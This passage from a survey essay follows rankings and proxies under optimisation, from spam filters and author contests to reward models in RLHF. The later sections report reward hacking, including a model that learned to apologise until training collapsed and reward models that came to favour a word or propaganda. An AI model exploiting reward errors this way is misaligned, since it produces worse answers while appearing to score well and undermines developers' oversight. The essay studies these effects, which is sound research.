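If β is positive and below 1 + δ, the predictions converge to αf*/(1 + δ − β). This is a multiple of f*, so the items end up in order of f* even though the absolute numbers are wrong. If the operator rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, the order converges for any positive β.

Hardt's example is a platform where 90% of a click comes from the display ranking and 10% from quality. With rescaling, a measure of the angle between the ranking's scores and true quality shrinks by at least a tenth each round. Scores that start with no relation to quality would reach a correlation of at least 0.97 with it after 20 rounds. Unlike the earlier convergence theorems, this result is a proof that the scores come to track quality, and it includes a rate.

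The proof depends on what f* contains, which is anything that affects clicks regardless of the ranking, not just quality. If a seller buys the same number of clicks every month, or a misleading title attracts extra clicks at any position, those clicks become part of the signal that retraining finds.

The ranking can also be wrong if some items benefit more than others from a high position. Suppose one video has a stable signal of 1 and a feedback coefficient, β, of 0.5, while a worse one has 0.8 for both. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, so the worse video ranks first. A penalty of δ = 4 changes these to 0.22 and 0.19, so the better video ranks first. The penalty makes predictions respond less to the latest data, so Hardt arrives at something close to Frankel and Kartik's advice for a different reason.

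Hardt's theorem doesn't seem to cover the worked example, though. Page owners in that example game more when the weight is larger, and some increase their gaming more than others, which changes the relationship between score and quality. Ranking by that score never puts the pages in order of q while the weight stays above zero, no matter how often the engine retrains.

### Who moves first

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the operator commits to a rule and everyone else reacts. Zrnic and colleagues argue that this order depends on how fast each side adapts. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can find the messages that get past it, so the operator leads and they follow. But if the operator retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer gains nothing by beating the current filter. He needs messages that will do well against a filter retrained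 on them, which makes him the leader.

People sometimes lead an algorithm this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had risen.

Zrnic and colleagues proved that in two standard learning problems, both sides do at least as well, and sometimes better, when the operator lets the other side lead, although one would expect the operator to lose. In the first problem, an operator uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's features, and people can shift their features by up to B units. Here are the results when B is 3 and the true relationship between features and outcome has a strength of 1.

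| | Operator leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| How far people shift their features | 3 | 1 |
| What they gain in predicted outcome | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| What this adds to the operator's loss | 0.45 | 0.25 |

When people move first, a shift of size m gains them m/(1 + m²), because the operator responds to a larger shift by giving the features less weight. The gain is greatest at m = 1, so they shift no further than that. If B is 1 or less, the order of moves makes no difference.

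The operator's formula in this example has no constant term, so it can't subtract a shift that everyone makes. Frankel and Kartik's operator can, so an equal shift does it no harm. The second problem, logistic regression, is more convincing because only the unqualified people manipulate. In simulations with 100 data points, both sides preferred the people to lead when the permitted shift was 2 units and at most half of the people were qualified. When the permitted shift was 1 unit, or when 90% were qualified, it made no difference who led.

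A more serious difficulty for rankings is that Zrnic and colleagues treat the people being classified as one player who chooses a single overall level of manipulation. Ten thousand separate spammers would all benefit if everyone held back, but each one's mail barely affects the filter, so each has a reason to send as much as he can. The drivers got the result they wanted only because they coordinated. Against uncoordinated manipulators, a fast operator seems more likely to end up at a settled rule like the 0.59 in the worked example, where Frankel and Kartik's advice to commit still applies.

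### Rules that reward improvement

All the models so far treat effort as waste, but the optimists of 2010 hoped that manipulators would eventually find it easier to produce quality. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when a rule can make this happen. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. These activities affect measurable features, which are all the operator sees.

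One of their examples is a review site that ranks restaurants by two signals, the quality of their reviews and the number of people who visit. A restaurant's owner can pay for reviews, pay people to visit, or improve the restaurant, which raises both signals. Suppose a unit of effort spent on improvement raises each signal by 2, and a unit spent on faking one signal raises only that signal, by 3.

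| Weights on reviews and visits | Gain from improving | Gain from the best fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ½ and ½ | 2 | 1.5 |

If the site ranks only by reviews, the owner buys reviews. If it weights both signals equally, or gives reviews any weight between one third and two thirds, she improves the restaurant.

Now suppose that faking becomes easier, and a unit of effort spent on it raises one signal by 5. An owner who splits her effort equally between the two fakes raises each signal by 2.5, which is more than improvement would. No weights can then make improvement worthwhile, and neither can any more complicated rule that never penalises a higher signal. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if people can't raise their signals by moving effort from the desired activities to others, a weighted sum with suitable weights is enough to reward the desired activities.

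The site could fix this by adding a third signal that improvement also raises by 2 and that takes separate effort to fake. An owner who splits her effort among three fakes would raise each signal by 1.67, so improvement wins again if all three have equal weight. The optimists' argument for adding heuristics therefore holds if quality raises the new signal and people can't fake it along with the others. A third signal that rises automatically when someone buys a review would add nothing.

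To use this result, an operator needs to know how much each signal would rise if a particular owner cooked better or paid for a fake. The 2s and 5s in the example are causal claims of this kind. Past data show only that good restaurants tend to have good reviews, so rewarding improvement is at least as hard as causal inference. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* shows that much the same applies to choosing the cost function for models like Jury and Contestant, so an operator can't avoid the problem by looking only at what each change costs.

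Changing the rule can provide some of the missing knowledge, because it works as an experiment. Suppose a search engine starts to reward longer recipes, and pages grow longer without readers becoming any more satisfied. If its operators measure satisfaction separately from length, they can learn that length was a sign of quality but didn't cause it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that people know how the rule works and always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who only need to pass a threshold, and who may not fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect their features. A restaurant owner seems closer to this case, since she has to guess what a review site rewards. If she underestimates how much improving her food would help, she may buy reviews even under a rule that rewards improvement.

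### Attackers who mislead a learning operator

When an operator learns from attackers' behaviour, attackers have a reason to behave misleadingly. For example, email senders can corrupt the mail used to train a filter. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a subtler version in which the attacker conceals what he wants.

They studied security patrols, but their example applies easily to reviews. Suppose a site can check only one of two product categories at a time, electronics or books. The site loses 1 from a successful fake in either category. The attacker gains 3 from a successful fake in electronics and 1 from one in books, but nothing if the site is checking that category. The site should check electronics three quarters of the time. The attacker then expects to gain ¾ from either category, and the site expects to lose ¼ if he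 chooses electronics.

The site doesn't know these values, so it tries different checking schedules and watches where the attacker goes. If he always acts as though both categories were worth 1 to him, the site will conclude that it should divide its time equally. When he then attacks electronics, his expected gain is 1.5 and the site's expected loss is ½, both twice what they were before. Someone who really valued the categories equally would behave the same way, so the site can't detect the deception by watching him.

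Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker in such games can always do best by misleading the defender into playing the strategy that is safest against the worst possible opponent. The defender could have worked out that strategy without any data about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning.

Gan and colleagues proposed that the defender commit to a policy for using what it learns. Suppose the site always checks books slightly less often than its estimates recommend, say 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who pretends to value both categories equally must then attack books to stay consistent. His payoff is only about ½, less than the ¾ he would get by behaving honestly. Some other pretence might still benefit him, so Gan and colleagues gave a method for computing the best policy overall.

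The model has one attacker who keeps up his pretence indefinitely, even when a different attack would earn more. Thousands of small sellers of fake reviews would find that hard to coordinate, but a single large merchant who supplies many of them might manage it.

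## Experiments in which authors compete for rank, 2017 to today

The effect of rankings on what people write is hard to study on the real web. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) notes that doing so seems to require the query logs of a large commercial search engine. Researchers have instead used game theory and small contests, in which authors repeatedly rewrite documents to rank higher for a query. In *Competitive Search* (2022), Kurland and Tennenholtz argue that this competition has consequences well beyond the need to fight spam. Even authors who never deceive anybody change what they write in response to a ranking, which changes what searchers can find.

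### When accurate ranking gives authors the wrong incentive

Most search methods are based on the probability ranking principle, which is to order documents by how likely they are to be relevant to the query. This works well for a fixed collection, but Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that another rule can serve searchers better when authors choose what to write with the ranking in mind.

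One analysis compares the highest possible total benefit to searchers with the total at the worst equilibrium, a state in which no author gains by being the only one to change. If two authors write equally well on every topic, the highest total is at most 1.5 times the total at the worst equilibrium under relevance ranking, and no other rule can guarantee a lower ratio. If authors differ in ability, the ratio can approach 2. With two authors, a rule that tosses a coin whenever two documents are close in quality lowers the worst case to 1.683.

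An invented example shows how a coin toss can help. Ann and Carl can each write one page, on either of two equally popular topics. Each number is a page's value to readers, which is also what its author gets if the page comes first.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Carl | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Readers get the most, a total of 1.98, if Ann writes on topic 2 and Carl on topic 1. But if the better page always comes first, Ann chooses topic 1, where she narrowly beats Carl. Carl would then get nothing from topic 1, so he writes a nearly worthless page on topic 2, and the total falls to 1.01. If a coin toss decides which of two close pages comes first, Ann would earn only 0.50 by sharing topic 1 with Carl, so she moves to topic 2 and readers get 1.98.

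The problem in this example comes from giving the whole reward to a page that is only slightly better. More accurate measurement can't fix it, because the search engine already measures quality perfectly and nobody fakes anything.

### Two authors who never come to rest

Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, asked whether authors who keep revising their pages ever stop. Each author in their model has a page she would write if rankings didn't matter, and she pays for moving away from it:

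payoff = chance of being ranked first − λ × distance from her preferred page

Suppose a page is a number between 0 and 1. Both authors would prefer to write 0, but searchers want 1. The engine ranks the page closest to 1 first and splits ties evenly. First place adds 1 to an author's payoff, and writing page x subtracts λx². Let λ be 0.8, so that writing exactly what searchers want subtracts 0.8. In this sequence of moves, every move raises the payoff of the author who makes it.

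| Move | A's page | B's page | A's payoff | B's payoff | Relevance of the top page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A improves | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B overtakes | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| A goes all the way | 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.29 | 1 |
| B gives up | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| A relaxes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B overtakes | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

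The race then begins again. Searchers get an ideal page for a while, but once B gives up, A has no reason to keep its page ideal. Madmon and colleagues proved that a game like this has no stable outcome whenever λ is above one half.

They proposed two smoother rules. Under the linear rule, with two authors, a page comes first with probability

½ + ½ × (the rival's distance from what searchers want − its own distance)

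A small improvement now gains an author a little more exposure instead of all of it. Each author's best page no longer depends on what her rival does, and in the example both authors stop at 1/(1 + 2λ), or 0.38. Madmon and colleagues proved that authors who keep making worthwhile changes always settle under this rule. But the top page's relevance stays at 0.62, whereas it sometimes reached 1 when one page got all the exposure.

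The other rule is softmax, which makes a page's chance of coming first proportional to e^(−β × distance). If one of two pages is closer by 0.1, it comes first 52% of the time when β is 1 and 62% when β is 5. Madmon and colleagues found a case in which authors can cycle even under softmax, but their simulations of two authors always settled under it, while most of the simulated contests under strict relevance ranking did not. Softmax with a β of 5 or 10 also gave searchers more relevant top pages on average than strict ranking did.

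These simulations probably exaggerate how often authors would cycle. If each author's penalty for writing exactly what searchers want is at most half the value of first place, both can keep doing so, because they share first place and neither gains by changing their page. This condition nearly always held, because the simulations drew starting pages and searchers' wishes at random and kept λ at 1 or below. But the simulated authors could change their pages only in steps of fixed sizes, so they would seldom have matched searchers' wishes exactly.

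Strict ranking also looks better in the model of Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), who proved in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* that authors always reach a stable outcome under it. Authors in this model choose a topic from a finite list, so they can't keep overtaking each other by ever smaller improvements. Whether authors settle under strict ranking therefore depends on how finely they can adjust their pages and how much they lose by doing so.

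### Students who copied the winners

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) tested what authors do when they don't know the ranking rule. They ran a contest in which students wrote short plain-text documents and revised them over repeated rounds in response to the rankings. The students' main strategy was to make their documents gradually more like those that had ranked highest in earlier rounds. This is sensible when the rule is secret, because past winners are the best available evidence of what it rewards.

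Copying makes the documents more alike. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* cites the student contests as evidence that competition for rank reduces the variety of topics in a collection, even when authors use only legitimate methods. Ben Basat and colleagues describe how this can hurt readers. A page may have some sections that other pages also cover and some that appear nowhere else. Its owner cares most about popular searches, which match the common sections, so she removes the unique ones to make the page look more focused. The page may then rank higher for the popular search, but readers who wanted the unique material can no longer find it.

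Later work made the setting more realistic. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) moved from contests over one query to contests over several, and included bots that submitted the same document every round. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) used the Internet Archive to recover past versions of pages that ranked highly in the 2009 web collection that Cormack and colleagues used to test spam filtering. Some of the changes resembled those in the student contests. The resemblance is only suggestive, because archived pages don't show why their owners changed them.

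### Contests between language models

Language models can play many more rounds than students can. Mordo and others built LEMSS, a platform for simulating ranking contests between language models. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) used this platform to test whether training a model on rankings makes it a better competitor.

Each contest was about one query and lasted 30 rounds. The agents, typically five, started with the same short document, which human judges had rated highly relevant. From the second round on, they all revised their documents at once. They saw only how the ranker ordered the documents, not its scores or method. Each test used 50 contests on queries that hadn't appeared in training.

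Mordo and colleagues trained an agent on the highest- and lowest-ranked versions of a document, making it more likely to write text like the first and less likely to write text like the second. In *static* training, the versions came from a model rewriting one document several times without rivals. In *dynamic* training, they came from copies of the model competing for 30 rounds on each of 450 queries, so they also reflected how rivals respond.

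The table gives the share of rounds that the trained agent won, with the best untrained rival's share in brackets. An agent with no advantage would win 20%.

| Model and training | Against different models | Against untrained copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | 29% (20%) | 58% (17%) |
| Mistral, dynamic | 60% (11%) | 75% (10%) |
| Gemma, dynamic | 34% (19%) | 54% (15%) |
| Qwen, dynamic | 33% (18%) | 49% (16%) |
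| Llama, dynamic | 24% (24%) | 59% (14%) |

Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training but gained the most against different opponents, while Llama gained nothing against them. Mistral did far better after dynamic training than after static training, so knowing what the ranker prefers was only part of the advantage. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

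The trained agents' advantage was largest in the first round, when relevance annotations rated their documents significantly more relevant than the untrained agents' documents. By round 30 the untrained agents had partly caught up, as all the agents moved towards similar, highly relevant documents. Mordo and colleagues compare this convergence to the copying in the student contests.

Both kinds of agent eventually almost stopped changing their documents. They settled under a strict ranking rule, which seems to contradict the two-author cycle. One possible explanation is that the cycle depends on a penalty for departing from the original document, and a language model faces no such penalty. Without it, an agent in first place has no reason to move back toward its original document.

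A document can become more relevant and still be wrong, so rising relevance isn't necessarily the outcome that optimists about search hoped for. Mordo and colleagues also measured the share of a revised document's sentences that followed from the original. That share stayed above half during the first four rounds, but a good deal of the text could still be new, and the measure can't check whether new material is accurate. The trained agents stayed closer to the original than the untrained ones in most rounds, so their higher rankings didn't come from inventing more.

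### Twenty rounds of rewriting for an AI ranker

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured rank and quality separately, using a different language model for each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged their quality. The three models come from different companies, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own style.

The documents covered six domains. The ranker recommended products in three of them (retail, video games and books) and looked for answers to questions in the other three (web, news and debate). Gao and colleagues used 20 queries in each domain, with five to ten documents per query, and ran the experiment five times, for 20 rounds each time.

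Each round had three steps:

1. The ranker ordered the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and Gao and colleagues averaged the results.
2. A simple statistical model compared the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length, headings, bold text, citations and similarity to the query. It picked the five that best distinguished the winners and set the winners' average on each as a target.
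3. The rewriter moved about 29% of the other documents towards those targets. It had instructions to preserve factual claims and invent nothing.

Every five rounds, the judge scored each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winners' profile and its quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that closer documents were always better, and 0 would mean that closeness did not help predict quality.

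| Domain | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Quality at start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation between how much a document looked like a winner and how good it was fell in every domain, by 0.068 on average, though it was still positive at the end. Quality changed little. It rose in retail and fell in the other five domains, but it fell by more than a tenth of a point only in books.

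That sign was weak from the start, when the correlation averaged 0.12 across the six domains. By the end it averaged 0.05. Most of the fall came in the first five rounds, which brought the average down to 0.07, and afterwards it stayed between 0.05 and 0.07. The average seems to have dropped early and then levelled off rather than declined steadily, although the correlation varied a lot within individual domains. In news, for example, it was 0.19 after 15 rounds and 0.06 after 20.

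Rewriting might have weakened the correlation whatever its aim, so Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen targets in three domains.

| Domain | Change with the winners' targets | Change with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The correlation fell more with the winners' targets, which suggests that chasing rank caused the decline, but the comparison is imperfect because the two versions started at different correlations. In debate, the correlation began at 0.104 in the main experiment and at 0.009 in the control, a gap larger than the fall that the control is meant to explain. The control also ran only three times per domain.

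In a second control, the ranker kept ranking documents but nobody rewrote them. Gao and colleagues report only that documents in two domains stayed exactly as similar to one another as before. Unchanged documents are bound to give that result, so it doesn't help explain the correlation.

The documents hardly became more alike in the main experiment either. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the largest increase was 0.014, and retail documents became slightly less alike. The students' documents had converged, perhaps because students could borrow a winner's content. The rewriter in this experiment mostly changed form, such as sentence length and the number of paragraphs, and kept each document's facts.

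Another language model checked 3,472 of those rewrites and found fabrication in only 3.4%. The evidence for the quality scores is weaker. Three people rated 60 documents, and their ratings correlated at 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge is an imperfect proxy. It could miss a small loss of accuracy that an expert reader would notice.

Another weakness of the main measure is that it uses a document's closeness to the winners' profile instead of its actual position. The ranker may still have placed good documents first for reasons that the 25 features don't capture. Also, as more documents move towards the profile, they differ less in how close they are to it, which could weaken the correlation even if the ranker worked as well as before. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence against tracking.

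Gao and colleagues also made the authors simpler than real ones. Each author responded only to the current round, ignored what rivals might do next, and received an unusually clear account of what had won. Real site owners would have to infer this from partial and delayed results, so their pages would probably change more slowly.

### What happens if the ranker changes

Mordo and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both kept the ranker fixed throughout each contest, so no operator updated it between rounds in response to the rewritten documents. Ben Basat and colleagues explicitly left such changes out of their theory. The contests therefore show only how authors adapt to a fixed ranker. A real operator could have noticed after five rounds that length or bold text no longer indicated quality, and given it less weight.

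Mordo and colleagues tested agents on rankers they hadn't been trained for. The best agent won 60% of rounds against different models under E5, the ranker it was trained on, but only 27% to 29% under three other rankers. An agent trained on another ranker, Contriever, still won 44% to 58% under rankers new to it, including Okapi BM25, which matches words instead of comparing meanings. So replacing the ranker can remove most of an author's advantage, but an operator can't rely on it to do so.

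An operator can also design the ranker to account for rewriting. *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations* (Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues, 2023) presents methods for estimating relevance in collections where authors have changed their documents to rank higher. These methods substantially outperformed leading ones that did not account for such changes. This advantage may not last once authors start writing for the new methods, since spam filters lost much of theirs at that point.

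The CHASE experiment could be extended to test this. After each round, the judge would score a sample of the rewritten documents, and the operator would refit the ranker to those scores before the authors wrote again. Measuring the result would require separate human ratings, because the ranker might learn the judge's mistakes. Comparing the fixed and updated rankers after 20 rounds would show whether retraining restores the lost correlation or, as in the simple models of retraining, settles at a ranking that is still distorted.

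## Reward models and leaderboards for AI systems, 2022 to today

Developers of language models need to rank things that have no simple test of quality, such as two summaries of the same article. They commonly ask people which of two answers is better. A leaderboard counts such choices to rank whole models. A reward model learns from such choices to score individual answers, and the developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly.

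### From choices to scores

Both methods usually rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a score rᵢ, and the chance that people prefer i to j is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The odds that item i beats item j are e^(rᵢ − rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are their scores, so the odds for A over C equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. If people prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they prefer B to C in 75 of 100, the odds are 3 to 1. The formula then gives odds of 4.5 to 1 for A over C, or 82%, even though nobody has compared A with C.

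Real choices never fit the scores exactly, so the operator picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. One score per item also can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A leaderboard needs only one score for each model, while a reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. A reward model is therefore itself a language model, altered to output a number instead of text. It is trained on pairs of answers until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number.

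### An optimiser that nobody told to cheat

In the contests over email, links and reviews, people sought rankings they hadn't earned. With a reward model, the training process can manipulate the scores without anyone intending it, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model is wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed.

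Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion adjustable weights. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

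They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

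best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas the true reward rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first formula gives a gain of 0.83 for choosing the best of 10 answers. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using only values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

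They also printed the winning answers to one question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to choose from | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as the number of answers grows. The gold score rises up to the correct answer, drops, and then recovers, because a single question is much noisier than an average over many. The last row also shows a weakness in the method, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge and is therefore a proxy too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledged that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

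Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers worked like stopping training early, and didn't improve the reward available at any given distance from those answers.

Some newer methods train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

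### Why changing the proxy can help

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theory of why true reward rises and then falls. As in Neth's example with two good things, the proxy includes only some of the attributes that a person cares about, and an optimiser with limited resources eventually takes resources from the rest.

The paper's example is a content recommendation platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't total more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, so the true value is 16, and the platform's proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the system raises the proxy by lowering diversity and well-being equally, the true value rises to 20, when all four attributes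 are at 5, then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under fairly general conditions, any fixed proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually does harm. If that attribute can fall far enough, the harm has no limit.

They also proved that updating the proxy can prevent this. At each point the person works out how much true value a little more of each attribute would add for the resources it takes, and the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest figures. At the platform's starting point, these are revenue and engagement, so the original proxy was good until the attributes' figures became equal. The proxy only has to change before it stops being useful. It doesn't have to become more complicated, as the optimists of 2010 expected search engines would.

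This guarantee holds only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If it can waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The updates alone guarantee improvement but not the best possible outcome, which also requires the optimiser to leave every attribute outside the current proxy untouched. The hardest condition to meet is that the person must know which neglected attribute currently matters most.

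### Four rounds of retraining

Developers update reward models by collecting new judgments on the language model's latest answers, training a new reward model and optimising again. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to predict what this would achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the rewards add up to

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

After k rounds, the reward exceeds that of a single round by βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Retraining should always help, but by less each time.

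In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their language model had 410 million weights and most of their reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion weights simulated the human judges.

In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote two answers to 1,000 instructions. The simulated judge picked the better answer in each pair, a new reward model learned from these choices, and the language model trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the procedure and ran nearly every version eight times.

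| Part of the procedure | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new reward model | Latest round only, all rounds pooled, or an equal sample from each | All rounds pooled |
| Scores to optimise | Latest reward model, or several combinations of all of them | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting point for the language model | The original model, last round's model, or a blend | The original model |

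Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the true reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance however Wolf and colleagues combined the data, provided each round began from the original language model. But the gains faded after three rounds for most designs, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in all of them. The average scores also did not show the whole problem, because the full distributions of proxy and true scores drifted apart again in every round as the language model moved further from its starting point.

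Pooling worked best mainly because it gave the reward model more training data. By the fourth round, the pooled set held 4,000 comparisons and each alternative held 1,000. The equal sample also covered all four rounds but did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the number of comparisons seems to matter more than their variety. Wolf and colleagues gave the same explanation, and it agrees with the earlier finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. Pooling may also stop old tricks from returning. A language model that restarts from the original each time can rediscover a trick from round one, and a reward model trained only on round four may no longer detect it. The simulated spammers of 2004 benefited from this kind of forgetting when the filter stopped treating their overused words as signs of spam.

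The pooling result alone may show only the value of more data, not of retraining, because Wolf and colleagues didn't compare it with a single round of 4,000 comparisons. But the version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in round four than in round one, so fresh data helped even when the amount stayed the same.

The starting point of each round mattered because a language model that had learned to exploit one reward model seldom recovered. When each round started with the previous round's model, the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the old and new models gave steady improvement but couldn't fix the worst runs. A search engine has no equivalent of the best option, resetting the model, because it can't return web authors to what they were writing before they learned its rules.

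This is the most direct evidence in any of these contests that retraining can bring a proxy closer to its target. For about three rounds the result looks like tracking. After that it looks more like containment, with a remaining gap that more rounds might or might not close. Wolf and colleagues point out that the theorem that guarantees retraining will settle doesn't apply here, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the language model trained against it. They also used small models and a simulated judge whose standards never changed. Confident or flattering answers can win over human judges, and fresh labels would then contain the same error every time.

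### Limits on what new comparisons can fix

Part of the reason for fading gains may be that comparisons carry little information. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a ceiling for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is small, the developer stops optimising too soon. If K is large, M limits the true reward, and further optimisation can't raise it.

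If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%, and doubling it from its level at 600 would take about 130 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, and √(log M) closely fitted the best achievable reward. Plain log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M clearly didn't fit.

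The proof assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. Repeated rounds break that assumption because they collect comparisons on the answers that the language model currently favours. That may be why fresh data helped in the four-round experiment even when the amount stayed the same.

New comparisons can also train a reward model to favour the wrong features. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Judges preferred those answers because they were better, but a comparison records only which answer won, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. The same thing happened, to a smaller extent, when they replaced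 the word with brand promotion or political propaganda and used best-of-n sampling.

The judges in this experiment made no mistakes, but the reward model learned to reward something that accompanied quality instead of quality itself. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. Hahm and colleagues report that existing remedies, including repeated rounds, couldn't remove the bias without making the answers worse.

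Retraining a reward model may even strengthen its errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that ordinary training treats the current reward model as permanent, although the language model's answers will influence the next one. They calculated this missing effect and showed that a language model trained to account for it would avoid answers whose scores are currently too high. Without that correction, the language model can exploit an error and produce data that reinforces it, creating a loop. In their tests on small networks, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Adding a penalty for the missing effect prevented the loop in those tests and improved the answers of a language model with a billion weights.

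Other recent work tries to adapt the reward model faster or make it harder to exploit from the start. According to *CoRe* (2026), a video generator can escape a fixed reward model within a few hundred training updates, too quickly for methods that wait for new human labels. CoRe therefore continually refits the reward model on the generator's current output. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a reward model and a language model adapt together, the cheating may continue in a form that is harder to detect.

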